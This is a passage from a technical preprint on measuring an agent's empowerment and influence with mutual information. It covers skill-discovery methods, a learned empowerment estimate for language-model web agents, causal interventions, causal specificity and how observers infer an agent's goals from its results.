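Other researchers replaced mutual information altogether. *COLLIE* (2026) explains that maximising mutual information can produce static behaviour because it does not encourage exploration, and that METRA (Park et al., 2024) uses a different measure of dependence for this reason. METRA accounts for the distance between outcomes, measured by the time needed to get from one state to another. Two options that end a millimetre apart have 1 bit of mutual information, as do two that end a kilometre apart, if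 the guesser can always tell which option was used. A measure based on distance favours the second pair, so it encourages the agent to travel, but it no longer measures how well an observer could name the option.

Both approaches remain in use. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) divides the field into methods that maximise mutual information and methods that maximise distance. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) describes mutual information with a learned guesser as a common formulation. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) starts from variety minus imprecision instead, because it directly rewards variety in the states. *UpSkill* (2026) applies the mutual-information objective to language models to make their responses more varied.

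The division is not sharp. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports that Zheng and colleagues reinterpreted METRA in terms of mutual information and used that reinterpretation to develop a related method. The Atari paper's own system, Wayfarer, learns its options while it works on a task, so the task affects which options it discovers.

### An estimate for language-model agents

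Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, applied a learned estimate to agents that read a description of their situation and write their next action in words. They measured how much the current action $a_t$ reveals about a later state $s_*$, a random number of steps ahead, given the current state $s_t$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(s_* \mid s_t, a_t)}{p(s_* \mid s_t)}\right].$$

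The score depends on what the agent does, so it measures effective empowerment rather than the maximum. It also applies to single actions, not options. An agent that always does the same thing in the same state scores zero, and the variety in the agents' actions in these experiments came partly from giving them many goals.

Their program, EELMA, turns each text into a list of numbers and trains networks to pick the state that actually followed out of a batch that also contains states from other trials. It does this once with the action given and once without. The difference between the two results estimates the logarithm above. EELMA therefore predicts the outcome from the choice, the reverse of what the 2016 guesser did. Because the result is one estimate subtracted from another, it isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound.

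Song and colleagues first checked EELMA on a small grid and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between rods. Both are small enough that the researchers could calculate the score by counting what happened. EELMA's typical error was 0.056 bits on the grid and 0.158 bits on the puzzle. When they reworded the descriptions so that many different sentences could describe the same state, direct counting had errors of 0.302 and 0.438 bits, while EELMA's were 0.048 and 0.127.

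The scores also fell when the agents performed worse. When the agents were not told to reason step by step before acting, their scores dropped from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits on the puzzle.

The larger test used WebArena, a set of imitation websites with realistic tasks, and three models that newer ones have since replaced. The table gives the results for the tasks on a copy of Reddit.

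| Model | Tasks completed | Reward, reduced for slow completion | Estimated score, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 |

The model that completed the most tasks had the lowest score. Song and colleagues instead compare the scores with the reduced reward, which penalizes o3 for taking more steps. They report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the four websites and no clear relationship on the fourth, a shop. With only three models, these correlations are weak evidence that the score can replace a test of ability.

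In another experiment, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could manage an online shop. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average score of 0.365 bits, compared with −0.127 for invalid ones. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, which had only 22 invalid entries. Song and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the score could alert people when an agent gains access to something important. But the true average for an action can't be negative, so the −0.127 gives an idea of the error in these estimates.

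Song and colleagues add that having more options does not always mean having more power. One strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. Their score also leaves out an agent's influence on what other agents believe and decide.

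## What identifiability shows about influence

If an observer can infer an agent's choice from the outcome, the choice and the outcome are correlated. The choice may have changed the outcome. But the state of the world may instead have determined the choice, as in the example of the staircase light with a loose wire, or something else may have caused both.

Suppose rain falls on half of all days, and a commuter with a forecast that is never wrong takes her umbrella exactly when rain is coming. In the evening, a neighbour can tell whether she took it by checking whether the street is wet. The mutual information between her choice and the state of the street is therefore 1 bit, the maximum for two options, even though carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain. If she instead decides by tossing a coin, the street is wet on half of the days whether or not she takes the umbrella, and the mutual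 information is 0 bits.

### Observing a choice and setting it

Tossing the coin is a way of *intervening* on the umbrella. An ideal intervention on a variable, as Bourrat (2021) explains in *Measuring Causal Invariance Formally*, changes its value without changing any other variable at the same time. Raginsky describes an intervention as surgery on a list of rules. The commuter's world needs only three:

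- rain is coming or not, with equal probability;
- the commuter takes the umbrella if rain is coming;
- the street gets wet if rain is coming.

To intervene on the umbrella, we delete the rule that normally determines whether she takes it and choose a value ourselves. The umbrella does not appear in the rule for the street, so nothing happens to the street. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation "do" for interventions, which makes the difference easy to write down:

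$$P(\text{wet} \mid \text{umbrella}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{wet} \mid do(\text{umbrella})) = \tfrac12.$$

More generally, let $z$ stand for any circumstances that affect the outcome but are missing from the description of the starting state, such as the coming rain. With every probability conditional on $s_0$,

$$p(s_f \mid \Omega) = \sum_z p(s_f \mid \Omega, z)\,p(z \mid \Omega),$$

$$p(s_f \mid do(\Omega)) = \sum_z p(s_f \mid \Omega, z)\,p(z).$$

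The two lines differ only in how they weight the circumstances. We learn something about the circumstances from observing which option an agent chose, but not from setting the option ourselves. If the experimenter draws the option at random, $p(z \mid \Omega)$ equals $p(z)$ and the two lines are the same. The same formula for mutual information then measures an effect of the choice.

The first algorithm of Gregor and colleagues meets this condition because it draws each option from a distribution that depends only on the starting state. Records of agents' own choices may not meet it. Song and colleagues, for example, scored language-model agents on actions the agents had picked. Such a score reflects an action's effects only if the description of the current state includes everything that influenced both the action and what came next.

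People can also ignore the coin toss that is supposed to decide what they do. If a commuter is assigned to leave her umbrella at home but takes it because the sky is black, carrying an umbrella is again correlated with a wet street. The experimenter should therefore measure how well an observer can use the state of the street to infer the result of the toss, rather than whether she carried the umbrella. The observer will do no better than chance because the toss has no effect on the weather.

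*Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2023) gives an example with more variables. An ice-cream shop sells more on warm days and on days when it advertises. More people also wear shorts on warm days. The number of people in shorts has 0.56 bits of mutual information with sales, while advertising has 0.41. An owner relying on these figures would try to increase sales by getting more people to wear shorts. But if the owner sets the two variables directly, the figure for shorts falls to zero. The figure for advertising stays at 0.41 because the weather had no influence on when the shop advertised.

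Observed information can also miss an effect. Suppose a gardener reads the commuter's forecast and waters the lawn exactly when no rain is coming. The lawn is wet every day, so its state doesn't show whether the gardener watered it. If the gardener flips a coin instead, the lawn is wet whenever the gardener waters it and half the time otherwise, so its state gives 0.31 bits of information about the gardener's choice. The table compares the two cases, in bits.

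| | Umbrella and street | Watering and lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows the forecast | 1 | 0 |
| Same, but the observer knows the forecast | 0 | 0 |
| Coin decides | 0 | 0.31 |
| Same, but the observer knows the forecast | 0 | 0.5 |

Telling the observer more about the starting state therefore can't replace random choice. An observer who knows the forecast already knows what both people did, so both score zero, even though watering affects the lawn and the umbrella doesn't affect the street.

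### Whether capacity is causal

Klyubin and colleagues write that mutual information is symmetric and therefore "acausal", whereas channel capacity requires complete control over the input and is therefore causal. The umbrella example shows that this is only partly right. In the neighbour's records, the street is always wet when the commuter takes the umbrella and never when she leaves it. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm returns a capacity of 1 bit for these probabilities. Searching for the best distribution over her options can't correct the error, because the error is in the probabilities of the outcomes. With the probabilities from the coin-toss experiment, the capacity is zero, but so is the mutual information for every distribution.

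Mutual information can also measure an effect even though it is symmetric. Raginsky considers a message that someone encodes, sends over a noisy line and decodes at the other end. The original and the decoded message give equal information about each other. If an experimenter changes the original, the probabilities of the possible decoded messages change to those an observer would see if the sender had chosen that message without interference. Overwriting the decoded message leaves the original unchanged. Mutual information measures this one-way influence correctly because nothing on the line affects which message the sender starts with.

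We can even calculate a capacity from effect to cause. On the perfect panel, each lit lamp goes with exactly one button, so the capacity from lamps to buttons is 2 bits, even though lighting lamp 3 with a battery does not press button 3.

Klyubin and colleagues are right about their own calculations, because they assume that the agent's actions are independent of the system's state. They describe this in a caption as an agent with "free will". This assumption makes their measure causal, while taking the maximum only removes the measure's dependence on the option distribution.

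### Causal specificity

Philosophers of science arrived at nearly the same measure while trying to explain why some causes seem more important than others. In James Woodward's theory, $C$ is a cause of $E$ if some ideal intervention on $C$ changes the value of $E$. By this criterion, a radio's power switch and its tuning dial are both causes of what a listener hears, but the dial can select among many stations, while the switch only turns the sound on or off.

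Woodward therefore added a notion of *causal specificity*, adapted from the philosopher David Lewis. Weber quotes the definition in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* A cause is specific if it has a number of possible states, many of them each lead to a single state of the effect, not too many lead to the same state, and most states of the effect can be reached this way. These are roughly the conditions for a high score in the observer's test, since they require precise results, few duplicate options and a wide variety of outcomes.

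To turn the definition into a number, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, used the mutual information between interventions on the cause and the resulting states of the effect:

$$I(E;\hat C) = H(E) - H(E \mid \hat C).$$

The hat on $\hat{C}$ means that an intervention sets the value of $C$. If $C$ is an option the experimenter draws at random and $E$ is the final state, specificity equals variety minus imprecision. Griffiths and colleagues also found that specificity is not well defined until someone chooses a probability distribution over the states of the cause.

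Weber discusses an example from Griffiths and colleagues, a fruit-fly gene called DSCAM. Cells copy the gene into RNA, then splice the copy by cutting pieces out and joining the rest. By splicing it in different ways, they can make 38,016 different proteins. If all the ways are equally likely, splicing has a specificity of $\log_2 38{,}016 \approx 15.2$ bits for the protein. The gene's DNA scores zero, as an agent that always chooses the same option does, because Griffiths and colleagues assume that the DNA is the same in every nerve cell of the fly's brain. But a mutation in the DNA could still change the protein.

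Weber thinks that counting every physically possible change would not solve the problem, because that would include changes that never happen in living things, such as rewriting the genetic code after each step in building a protein. He would count only changes that natural processes could produce with reasonable probability and that leave the rest of the organism working normally. By this standard, DNA has many possible states beyond those found in one fly, but splicing has hardly any, he argues, because altering the enzymes that do the cutting would usually stop it altogether. This resembles the problem of whether to count every possible code for a safe as an option for a thief who doesn't know the right one.

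The result also depends on where the first entropy comes from. Simoes and colleagues define *causal information gain* by taking $H(E)$ from the ordinary course of events and the remaining uncertainty from interventions. For the gardener's lawn, which is normally wet every day, this gives $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$ bits. A negative value makes sense for what they want to measure, which is how much intervening reduces uncertainty compared with leaving things alone, but it does not measure how well an observer could infer the choice.

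Simoes and colleagues also prove that their measure, causal information gain, can be zero when there is an effect. Suppose one button lights a lamp nine times in ten and another lights it one time in ten, and the agent always presses the first. The lamp's entropy is 0.47 bits when the agent chooses and also 0.47 bits when an experimenter sets either button, so the causal information gain is zero. If the experimenter instead picks the two buttons equally often and calculates both entropies from that experiment, the mutual information between button and lamp is 0.53 bits.

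### Range and one-to-one correspondence

In *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, Bourrat argues that "causal specificity" can refer to at least two concepts and that earlier measures mostly captured one of them. *Range of influence* concerns how many different results different interventions produce. *One-to-one specificity* concerns how closely each state of the cause corresponds to a single state of the effect, and the reverse. The measure that Griffiths and colleagues proposed captures range. For one-to-one specificity, Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott’s permissive and instructive cause distinction*, uses a quantity called the *variation of information*:

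$$VI(E;\hat C) = H(E \mid \hat C) + H(\hat C \mid E).$$

For options and final states, this is imprecision plus confusion. It is zero only if each option has one result and no two options share a result. The table gives both measures for four panels on which the agent uses all the buttons equally often. On the panel with crossed wires, each button lights its own lamp half the time and the next lamp the other half.

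| Panel | Range of influence, in bits | Imprecision | Confusion | Variation of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons, each with its own lamp | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four buttons, each with its own lamp | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four buttons, two for each of two lamps | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Four buttons with crossed wires | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The observer's test measures range, so it does not distinguish between the three panels that score 1 bit. Variation of information separates those three but gives the same value to the perfect panels with two and four buttons. Bourrat uses both measures to separate what biologists call *instructive* causes from *permissive* ones. In an analogy he takes from a biology textbook, a book's reviewers are instructive because they change its contents, while the printer is permissive because the book could not appear without one.

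*Effective information*, a measure from research on complex systems, fixes the distribution over interventions in advance. Hoel (2016) defines it in *When the map is better than the territory* as the mutual information between interventions and their effects when every possible intervention is equally likely. A light switch has 1 bit of effective information, and a dial with 256 settings that each produce a different brightness has 8 bits. Hoel compares the method to a randomised trial, in which researchers assign treatments by chance so that nothing about the patients affects which treatment they get.

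Hoel also argues that a coarser description of a system can have more effective information than a detailed one. Imagine a system with eight states. Each of the first seven leads to one of those seven at random, and the eighth always leads back to itself. If an experimenter sets all eight equally often, the effective information is just over half a bit. If the experimenter instead treats the first seven as a single state and sets the two resulting states equally often, the effective information is 1 bit.

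This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, by which a coarser description of the outcome can never raise the score for a fixed distribution. Here the distribution changes, because the experimenter sets the eighth state half the time instead of one time in eight. With that distribution, the detailed description also gives 1 bit. The gain therefore comes from the choice of distribution, as it did for the agent with 99 actions that all led to the same state. Hoel explains the gain by comparing the coarser model to a code that makes better use of a channel's capacity.

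### When every choice matters but none can be inferred

A positive score for randomly drawn options is evidence that the choice affects the outcome. A score of zero is harder to interpret. Mutual information is an average of non-negative divergences, so it is zero only if every option in use gives the same outcome probabilities. A capacity of zero therefore means that all options give the same outcome probabilities.

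An agent's choice can make a difference even when the agent has a capacity of zero. In the staircase example, an agent that doesn't look has zero capacity because someone else flips the other switch half the time. The table shows how the light ends up if it was off at the start.

| | Agent doesn't flip | Agent flips |
|---|---|---|
| Other person doesn't flip | Off | On |
| Other person flips | On | Off |

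Each column contains one "on" and one "off", so the light's final state gives no information about the agent's choice. The two entries in each row also differ, so whatever the other person did, the light would have been in the opposite state if the agent had chosen otherwise. The agent's choice therefore made a difference every time, even though it never changed the probability that the light would be on.

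Two definitions of causation give different answers in this case. Simoes and colleagues say that one variable has a *total causal effect* on another if some intervention on the first changes the probabilities of the second. The flip made by the agent that doesn't look has no such effect on the light. Under Woodward's criterion, as Bourrat states it, the flip is a cause if intervening on it changes the light's value, which happens whenever the other person's action stays the same.

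An observer who also sees the downstairs switch can detect this influence, because that switch shows which row of the table applies. The final light then reveals the agent's choice completely, and the score is 1 bit. In general, if circumstances $Z$ are independent of the option, then

$$I(\Omega; s_f, Z \mid s_0) = I(\Omega; s_f \mid Z, s_0) \ge I(\Omega; s_f \mid s_0).$$

The equality holds because $Z$ alone carries no information about the option. The second step is the data-processing inequality. A zero score therefore rules out only influence that is detectable from what the observer records.

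The agent on the stairs still can't use its influence to get the light on, because the chance is one half whatever it chooses. A score of zero correctly describes its control but not its influence.

### Weak influence

At the other extreme, a choice can have an effect that matters a great deal to people and still score almost nothing. Suppose a doctor chooses between two treatments by tossing a coin. With one, 50% of patients recover, and with the other, 60% do. The overall recovery rate is 55%, so the mutual information between treatment and recovery is

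$$H(0.55) - \tfrac12\left[H(0.5) + H(0.6)\right] \approx 0.9928 - 0.9855 \approx 0.007 \text{ bits},$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $p$. The effective number of options is about 1.005. An observer who sees whether the patient recovered can name the treatment correctly 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. But if the doctor treats 1,000 patients, about 100 more will recover with the better treatment.

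The score is so low partly because it depends on the square of the difference between the two probabilities. If the difference $\delta$ is small and the average probability is $\bar p$, then with equal use of both options

$$I \approx \frac{\delta^2}{8\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)\ln 2}.$$

Halving the difference therefore cuts the score to about a quarter. The score also depends on the chance of recovery without treatment. Raising the chance from 0% to 10% gives about 0.052 bits, seven times as much as raising it from 50% to 60%, although both add the same number of recoveries. A recovery is much stronger evidence of treatment when no one recovers without it.

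An effect of 0.007 bits is easy to miss. By the usual standards of a clinical trial, a researcher would need nearly 800 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The effect is also much smaller than the errors in Song and colleagues' learned estimates, which were typically about 0.05 bits or more even on simple tasks. An estimate close to zero is therefore not evidence that a choice has no important effect.

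Repeating the same choice makes a weak effect visible. If the doctor gives 1,000 patients the same treatment, about 500 or 600 will recover, depending on the treatment, and an observer who counts the recoveries will name the wrong treatment in fewer than one in a thousand series. Repetition does not help an observer on the staircase who sees only the final light, because the light will be on for about half the nights whichever choice the agent repeats.

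Even a precise measurement of the doctor's influence doesn't show how often the choice of treatment decided whether a patient recovered. If everyone who would recover with the weaker treatment would also recover with the better one, the choice matters for only 10% of patients. If instead 50% of patients would recover only with the better treatment, 40% only with the weaker one and 10% with either, the choice matters for 90%. The recovery rates are 50% and 60% in both cases, so the mutual information is the same. The observer's test detects whether the choice of option changes the probabilities of the outcomes, but it can't show whether a particular patient who recovered would also have recovered with the other treatment.

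## Identifying an intention and fulfilling it

An intention specifies what should happen, so a result can fulfil it or fail to. The observer's test instead treats an option as a label for a way of behaving, and the score doesn't depend on which result the agent wanted. The doctor who chose between two treatments presumably wanted patients to recover, but the score would still be 0.007 bits if the doctor had wanted them to stay ill.

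Suppose an electrician rewires the perfect panel so that each button lights the next lamp, and button 4 lights lamp 1. An observer who knows the new wiring can still infer the button from the lamp, so the mutual information between them is still 2 bits. But a visitor who doesn't know about the rewiring, and presses the button with the number of the lamp she wants, always gets the wrong lamp. If she wants lamp 3, for example, she presses button 3 and gets lamp 4.

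An observer who knows the wiring and her habit of pressing the matching button can also infer which lamp she wanted from the one that lights. If lamp 4 lights, she wanted lamp 3. The table compares her with other people who are equally likely to want each lamp.

| Person | Wiring | Information about the button, in bits | Information about the wanted lamp, in bits | Gets the wanted lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
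| Presses the matching button | Original | 2 | 2 | Always |
| Presses the matching button | Rewired | 2 | 2 | Never |
| Presses a button at random | Rewired | 2 | 0 | 25% of the time |
| Knows the new wiring | Rewired | 2 | 2 | Always |

The visitor in the second row gets the outcome she wants less often than someone who presses at random, regardless of their wishes. Yet her wish can be inferred with certainty from the lamp, which gives no information about what the random presser wants.

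### What learning the wiring adds

If the visitor can see the lamps, she can learn the wiring. Four buttons can be connected to four different lamps in 24 ways, and trying three buttons is enough to find out which wiring the electrician used. From then on, she presses button 2 when she wants lamp 3, and she always gets the lamp she wants.

It isn't obvious what she lacked before, since the panel hasn't changed. Its empowerment was 2 bits all along. Her subjective empowerment, which Wilson and colleagues calculate from what the agent believes, was also 2 bits, because she thought that each button lit its own lamp. The two figures agree even though she was wrong about every button. She lacked a correct belief about which button lights which lamp, and neither figure measures that. She did control which lamp came on, in the sense that a different press would have lit a different lamp. But she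 could get the lamp she wanted only by accident, for example if her finger slipped from button 3 to button 2. (Philosophers discuss related cases as "deviant causal chains".)

The panel could also adapt to her. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that a person who acts badly may be acting almost perfectly under the rules she believes the world follows. Their program estimates those rules from her actions. When she acts, it works out which state she expects to come next and takes the action that comes closest to producing that state in the real world. On the rewired panel, it would respond to a press of button 3 by pressing button 2. Twelve people tried the program on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The rules it estimated explained their actions better than the game's real rules did.

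To estimate these rules, the program must observe people pursuing known goals. An observer who knew the wiring but not the visitor's mistake would see lamp 4 light up and conclude that she wanted it. Observing her pursue a single known goal would not be enough, because if she always wants lamp 3 and presses button 3, she might believe that every button lights lamp 3.

With practice, an agent can learn even a mapping with no obvious pattern. In *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, Ganguly and Carmena describe how a monkey controlled a cursor with its brain signals through a program called a decoder. They then shuffled the decoder by randomly reassigning the weights it gave to the neurons, as Lebedev (2017) explains in a commentary on the paper. The shuffled decoder could no longer reliably predict the monkey's limb position, but the monkey completed 94% of trials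 correctly on days 3 to 8 of practice.

The shuffled decoder stayed the same from day to day, so the monkey had something to learn. If the electrician secretly rewired the panel at random before every press, the visitor would get the lamp she wanted 25% of the time, however long she practised. An observer who knew the wiring each time would still get 2 bits of information from the lamp about which button she pressed.

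### One-to-one and onto

A mapping from choices to results is *one-to-one* if different choices always have different results. It is *onto* a set of results if every result in the set comes from at least one choice. If chance plays no part and the agent uses all its options equally often, the final state fully identifies the option if and only if the mapping is one-to-one. But someone who knows the wiring can get whatever she wants only if the mapping is onto the set of results she might want. The table shows that a panel can have either property without the other.

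| Panel, for someone who might want any lamp | One-to-one | Onto | Empowerment, in bits | Lamps she can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four buttons, four lamps, one button for each | Yes | Yes | 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Four buttons with a lamp each, plus four lamps that no button lights | Yes | No | 2 | 4 of 8 |
| Six buttons, four lamps, two of them with a spare button | No | Yes | 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Four buttons, four lamps, two buttons for lamp 1 and none for lamp 4 | No | No | 1.58 | 3 of 4 |

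Empowerment is the same for the first three panels because it depends on how many lamps the agent can light, not on how many it might want to light but can't. Someone who wants one of the four unconnected lamps on the second panel can't light it by learning the wiring.

The rewired panel is both one-to-one and onto, and the visitor still never gets her lamp, because she presses the wrong buttons. Let $b(w)$ be the button she presses when she wants lamp $w$, and let $f(b)$ be the lamp that button $b$ lights. An observer can infer her wish if $f(b(w))$ is different for every $w$. She gets her wish if

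$$f(b(w)) = w \quad \text{for every } w.$$

If she always gets her wish, different wishes have different results, so an observer can always infer what she wanted. But an observer may also be able to infer her wish when she doesn't get it. On the rewired panel, $f(b(w))$ is the lamp after $w$, which is different for every wish but never the lamp she wants.

Bourrat's variation of information doesn't detect the rewiring either. It adds imprecision to confusion, and both are zero with either wiring.

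### Goal revelation

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the information that an observer gets about an agent's goal *goal revelation*. It is the mutual information between the goal $G$ that the agent pursues and the trajectory $\xi$ that results:

$$I(G;\xi \mid s_0) = H(G \mid s_0) - H(G \mid \xi, s_0).$$

The trajectory is the whole sequence of states, and each goal is defined by the set of trajectories that satisfy it. The agent pursues one goal at a time, and the observer starts by giving each of the $N$ possible goals the same probability. Goal revelation therefore can't exceed $\log_2 N$ bits, and it is zero if the agent behaves the same way whatever its goal. The formula doesn't depend on whether the trajectory satisfies the goal.

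A language model drafted this preprint and did its derivations, under the direction of one of the authors. The results discussed here are short enough to check by hand.

One result is that goal revelation doesn't change when someone scrambles the connections between goals and results. Suppose that pursuing goal $g$ now has the results that pursuing another goal, $\sigma(g)$, used to have, where $\sigma$ shuffles the list of goals:

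$$p_\sigma(\xi \mid g) = p(\xi \mid \sigma(g)).$$

(Every probability here is for the same starting state.) Goal revelation is also variety minus imprecision, $H(\xi) - H(\xi \mid G)$. The variety depends on the overall probability of each trajectory, and the imprecision is the average entropy for a single goal. As $g$ runs through the list of goals, $\sigma(g)$ runs through the same list in a different order, so neither average changes:

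$$\frac1N \sum_g p(\xi \mid \sigma(g)) = \frac1N \sum_g p(\xi \mid g),$$

$$\frac1N \sum_g H(\xi \mid G=\sigma(g)) = \frac1N \sum_g H(\xi \mid G=g).$$

However, the agent's success can change completely. Suppose that before the scrambling, an agent pursuing one goal never reached a different one by accident. If $\sigma$ moves every goal, pursuing any goal now has the results of pursuing a different one, so the agent never succeeds.

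Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example with two goals. Suppose a panel has two buttons and two lamps. Each button lights its own lamp nine times in ten, and otherwise a fuse blows and neither lamp lights. A person is equally likely to want either lamp and presses the matching button. If a lamp lights, an observer knows which one the person wanted. If the fuse blows, the observer still has the original 1 bit of uncertainty. Goal revelation is therefore $1 - 0.1 \times 1 = 0.9$ bits. If an electrician swaps the wires, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the person's success rate falls from 90% to zero.

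The friend who misreported one coin toss in ten conveyed only 0.53 bits because the listener couldn't tell which reports were wrong, whereas here the observer can see when the fuse has blown.

It follows that no amount of goal revelation guarantees any success, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a high success rate guarantees some goal revelation.

The proof of invariance assumes that the goals are equally likely. On an earlier panel, button 1 always lit lamp 1, and button 2 lit either lamp with equal probability. If someone wants lamp 1 on 60% of occasions and presses the matching button, goal revelation is 0.322 bits. If the electrician swaps the buttons' connections, it falls to 0.281 bits, because the person now uses the unreliable connection more often. But the maximum over all goal distributions is still 0.322 bits, because swapping the goals' probabilities offsets the swapped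 connections. Empowerment is also such a maximum, so it can't detect scrambling either.

### When the agent assigns its own labels

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that relabelling is harmless when the agent assigns the labels itself, as in Gregor and colleagues' training method. There, "option 7" has no meaning until the agent and the guesser settle on one. If options 7 and 12 swapped meanings, the agent could still do the same things, and neither option would have failed to do what it was supposed to. But the visitor's wish for lamp 3 has a meaning before she touches the panel.

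Training an agent to reach particular goals therefore requires something that ties each goal to its result. In *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018) trained agents whose goals were images of states the agents had seen before. The paper describes the training as a game between an imitator, which sees the goal and acts, and a teacher, which sees only the final state and has to guess the goal. In principle, the imitator could win while consistently swapping two scenes, producing B when shown A and A when shown B, as long as the teacher knew about the swap.

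Their program prevents this by how it guesses the goal. It converts the final state and each possible goal into lists of numbers, and gives a higher probability to goals that are more similar to the final state. A state's similarity to itself is always 1, the maximum. If the imitator ends in scene B, the teacher can't give scene A a higher probability than scene B, so the swap fails. The program still learns which differences between images matter. In the video game Seaquest, it learned to put its submarine where the goal image showed it and to ignore the fish, which it couldn't control.

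Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that ordinary training to reach goals also maximises the guesser's score, but with a guesser that never learns. The guesser always assigns higher probability to goals closer to the state the agent reached. The agent's reward therefore depends only on the distance between the goal and that state, and falls with the square of the distance.

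A fixed guesser can detect the rewired panel. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the person having wanted the lamp that is lit, and 0.033 to each of the others. If the person presses the matching button, the guesser scores $2 + \log_2 0.9 \approx 1.85$ bits on the original panel and $2 + \log_2 0.033 \approx -2.91$ bits on the rewired one. A guesser that learns from trials would score 2 bits on both. The fixed guesser is worse at estimating mutual information, but its low score on the rewired panel correctly indicates that the person is not getting what she wants.

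Choi and colleagues also tried guessers that learn only a little. One learned how much error to expect in each direction. In a two-dimensional world with random forces in one direction, it learned a spread of 1.65 in that direction and 0.37 in the other. It can therefore tolerate larger errors where the agent has little control, but it can't learn to treat "left" as "right". Another guesser learned a linear mapping from states to goals. Such a mapping can reverse left and right, so this guesser could give a perfect score to an agent that always went the wrong way.

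### Permuted keys

The same problem arises for people who design controls for others. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) wanted to train devices such as artificial limbs to interpret a user's signals without knowing what the user is trying to do. They considered maximising the information that the user's command $x$ gives about the next state $s'$, given the current state $s$. But randomly permuting the keys of a keyboard doesn't change this information, because each key still produces its own character.

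Their remedy is to add the information that the current state gives about the command:

$$I(s;x) + I(x;s' \mid s) = I(x;(s,s')).$$

They assume that people give less consistent commands when a device is hard to understand, because they get confused or try different keys to see what happens. The added term, $H(x) - H(x \mid s)$, rewards a device whose users react consistently to each state. Including $H(x)$ prevents a device from scoring well by frustrating its users so much that they always give the same command.

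In a test of this, 12 people moved a cursor to a target with a mouse whose direction of movement a program had rotated. The program tried up to 30 angles with each person, for ten attempts each, and looked for the angle with the highest score. People reached the targets faster with the angles it chose than with random ones, but it usually settled on either almost no rotation or a rotation of about 180 degrees.

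Rotating a mouse by 180 degrees also scrambles the wiring, since left becomes right and up becomes down. One participant coped by imagining the opposite of their normal movement, and found 90 degrees the hardest. The remedy therefore favours controls that are easy to learn, which may not be the ones that do what people expect at first. Participants rated their feeling of control at 4.92 out of 7 with the program and 4.08 with random angles, but the difference was not statistically significant.

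The remedy wouldn't help the visitor at the panel. All the lamps are dark before each press, so the state gives no information about which button she will press, and the added term is zero with either wiring. Even on a device whose state varies, the added term is useful only if users become less consistent when something is wrong, and a user who is confidently mistaken may not.

Reddy and colleagues also found cases in which ignoring commands helped the user. In recordings from Lunar Lander, an assistant kept players from crashing by overriding many of their commands. This made a player's command hard to infer from the next state, and the score based on that state tended to be lower when players did better. When the researchers used the state at the end of the game instead, the score tended to rise with success, because players who didn't crash immediately had more influence on what happened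 later.

### Two sources of lost identifiability

An observer may fail to identify a goal because the agent behaves in the same way for several goals, or because different behaviours have the same results. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the first *goal-policy aliasing* and the second *policy-trajectory ambiguity*. To separate them, let $Z$ be the agent's way of behaving, so that two goals share a value of $Z$ if the agent would always act alike for both. The uncertainty that remains about the goal is then

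$$H(G \mid \xi, s_0) = \underbrace{H(G \mid Z, s_0)}_{\text{aliasing}} + \underbrace{H(Z \mid \xi, s_0)}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

This holds because the goal determines the behaviour and affects the trajectory only through it. Once an observer knows the behaviour, the trajectory gives no further information about the goal. The observer can therefore work out the behaviour first and then the goal.

Suppose someone using the noisy panel, where each button lights its own lamp nine times in ten, has one of eight equally likely goals. Four are to light a particular lamp, and four are to keep a particular lamp dark. She presses button 3 both to light lamp 3 and to keep lamp 4 dark, and she likewise uses each of the other buttons for one goal of each kind. The eight goals therefore lead to only four behaviours. The 3 bits of entropy in her goal divide into 1 bit of aliasing, 0.63 bits of ambiguity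 and 1.37 bits of goal revelation.

Aliasing doesn't have to make her less successful. She lights lamp 3 on 90% of her attempts and keeps lamp 4 dark on about 97%, and she has no reason to press different buttons to help the observer. Ambiguity is more of a problem here because the wiring faults that cause it also cause her failures.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measured both losses in 50,000 simulated cases. In each case, an agent had eight actions with randomly generated chances of producing each of five outcomes, and it pursued each outcome with the action most likely to produce it. On average, the 2.32 bits of entropy in the goal consisted of 1.69 bits of ambiguity, 0.14 bits of aliasing and 0.50 bits of goal revelation. At least two goals shared the same best action in about a third of the cases. These proportions depend on how the researchers generated the probabilities, and their method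 made most actions unreliable.

The visitor at the rewired panel suffers from neither loss, yet she never attains her goal.

### The toggle board

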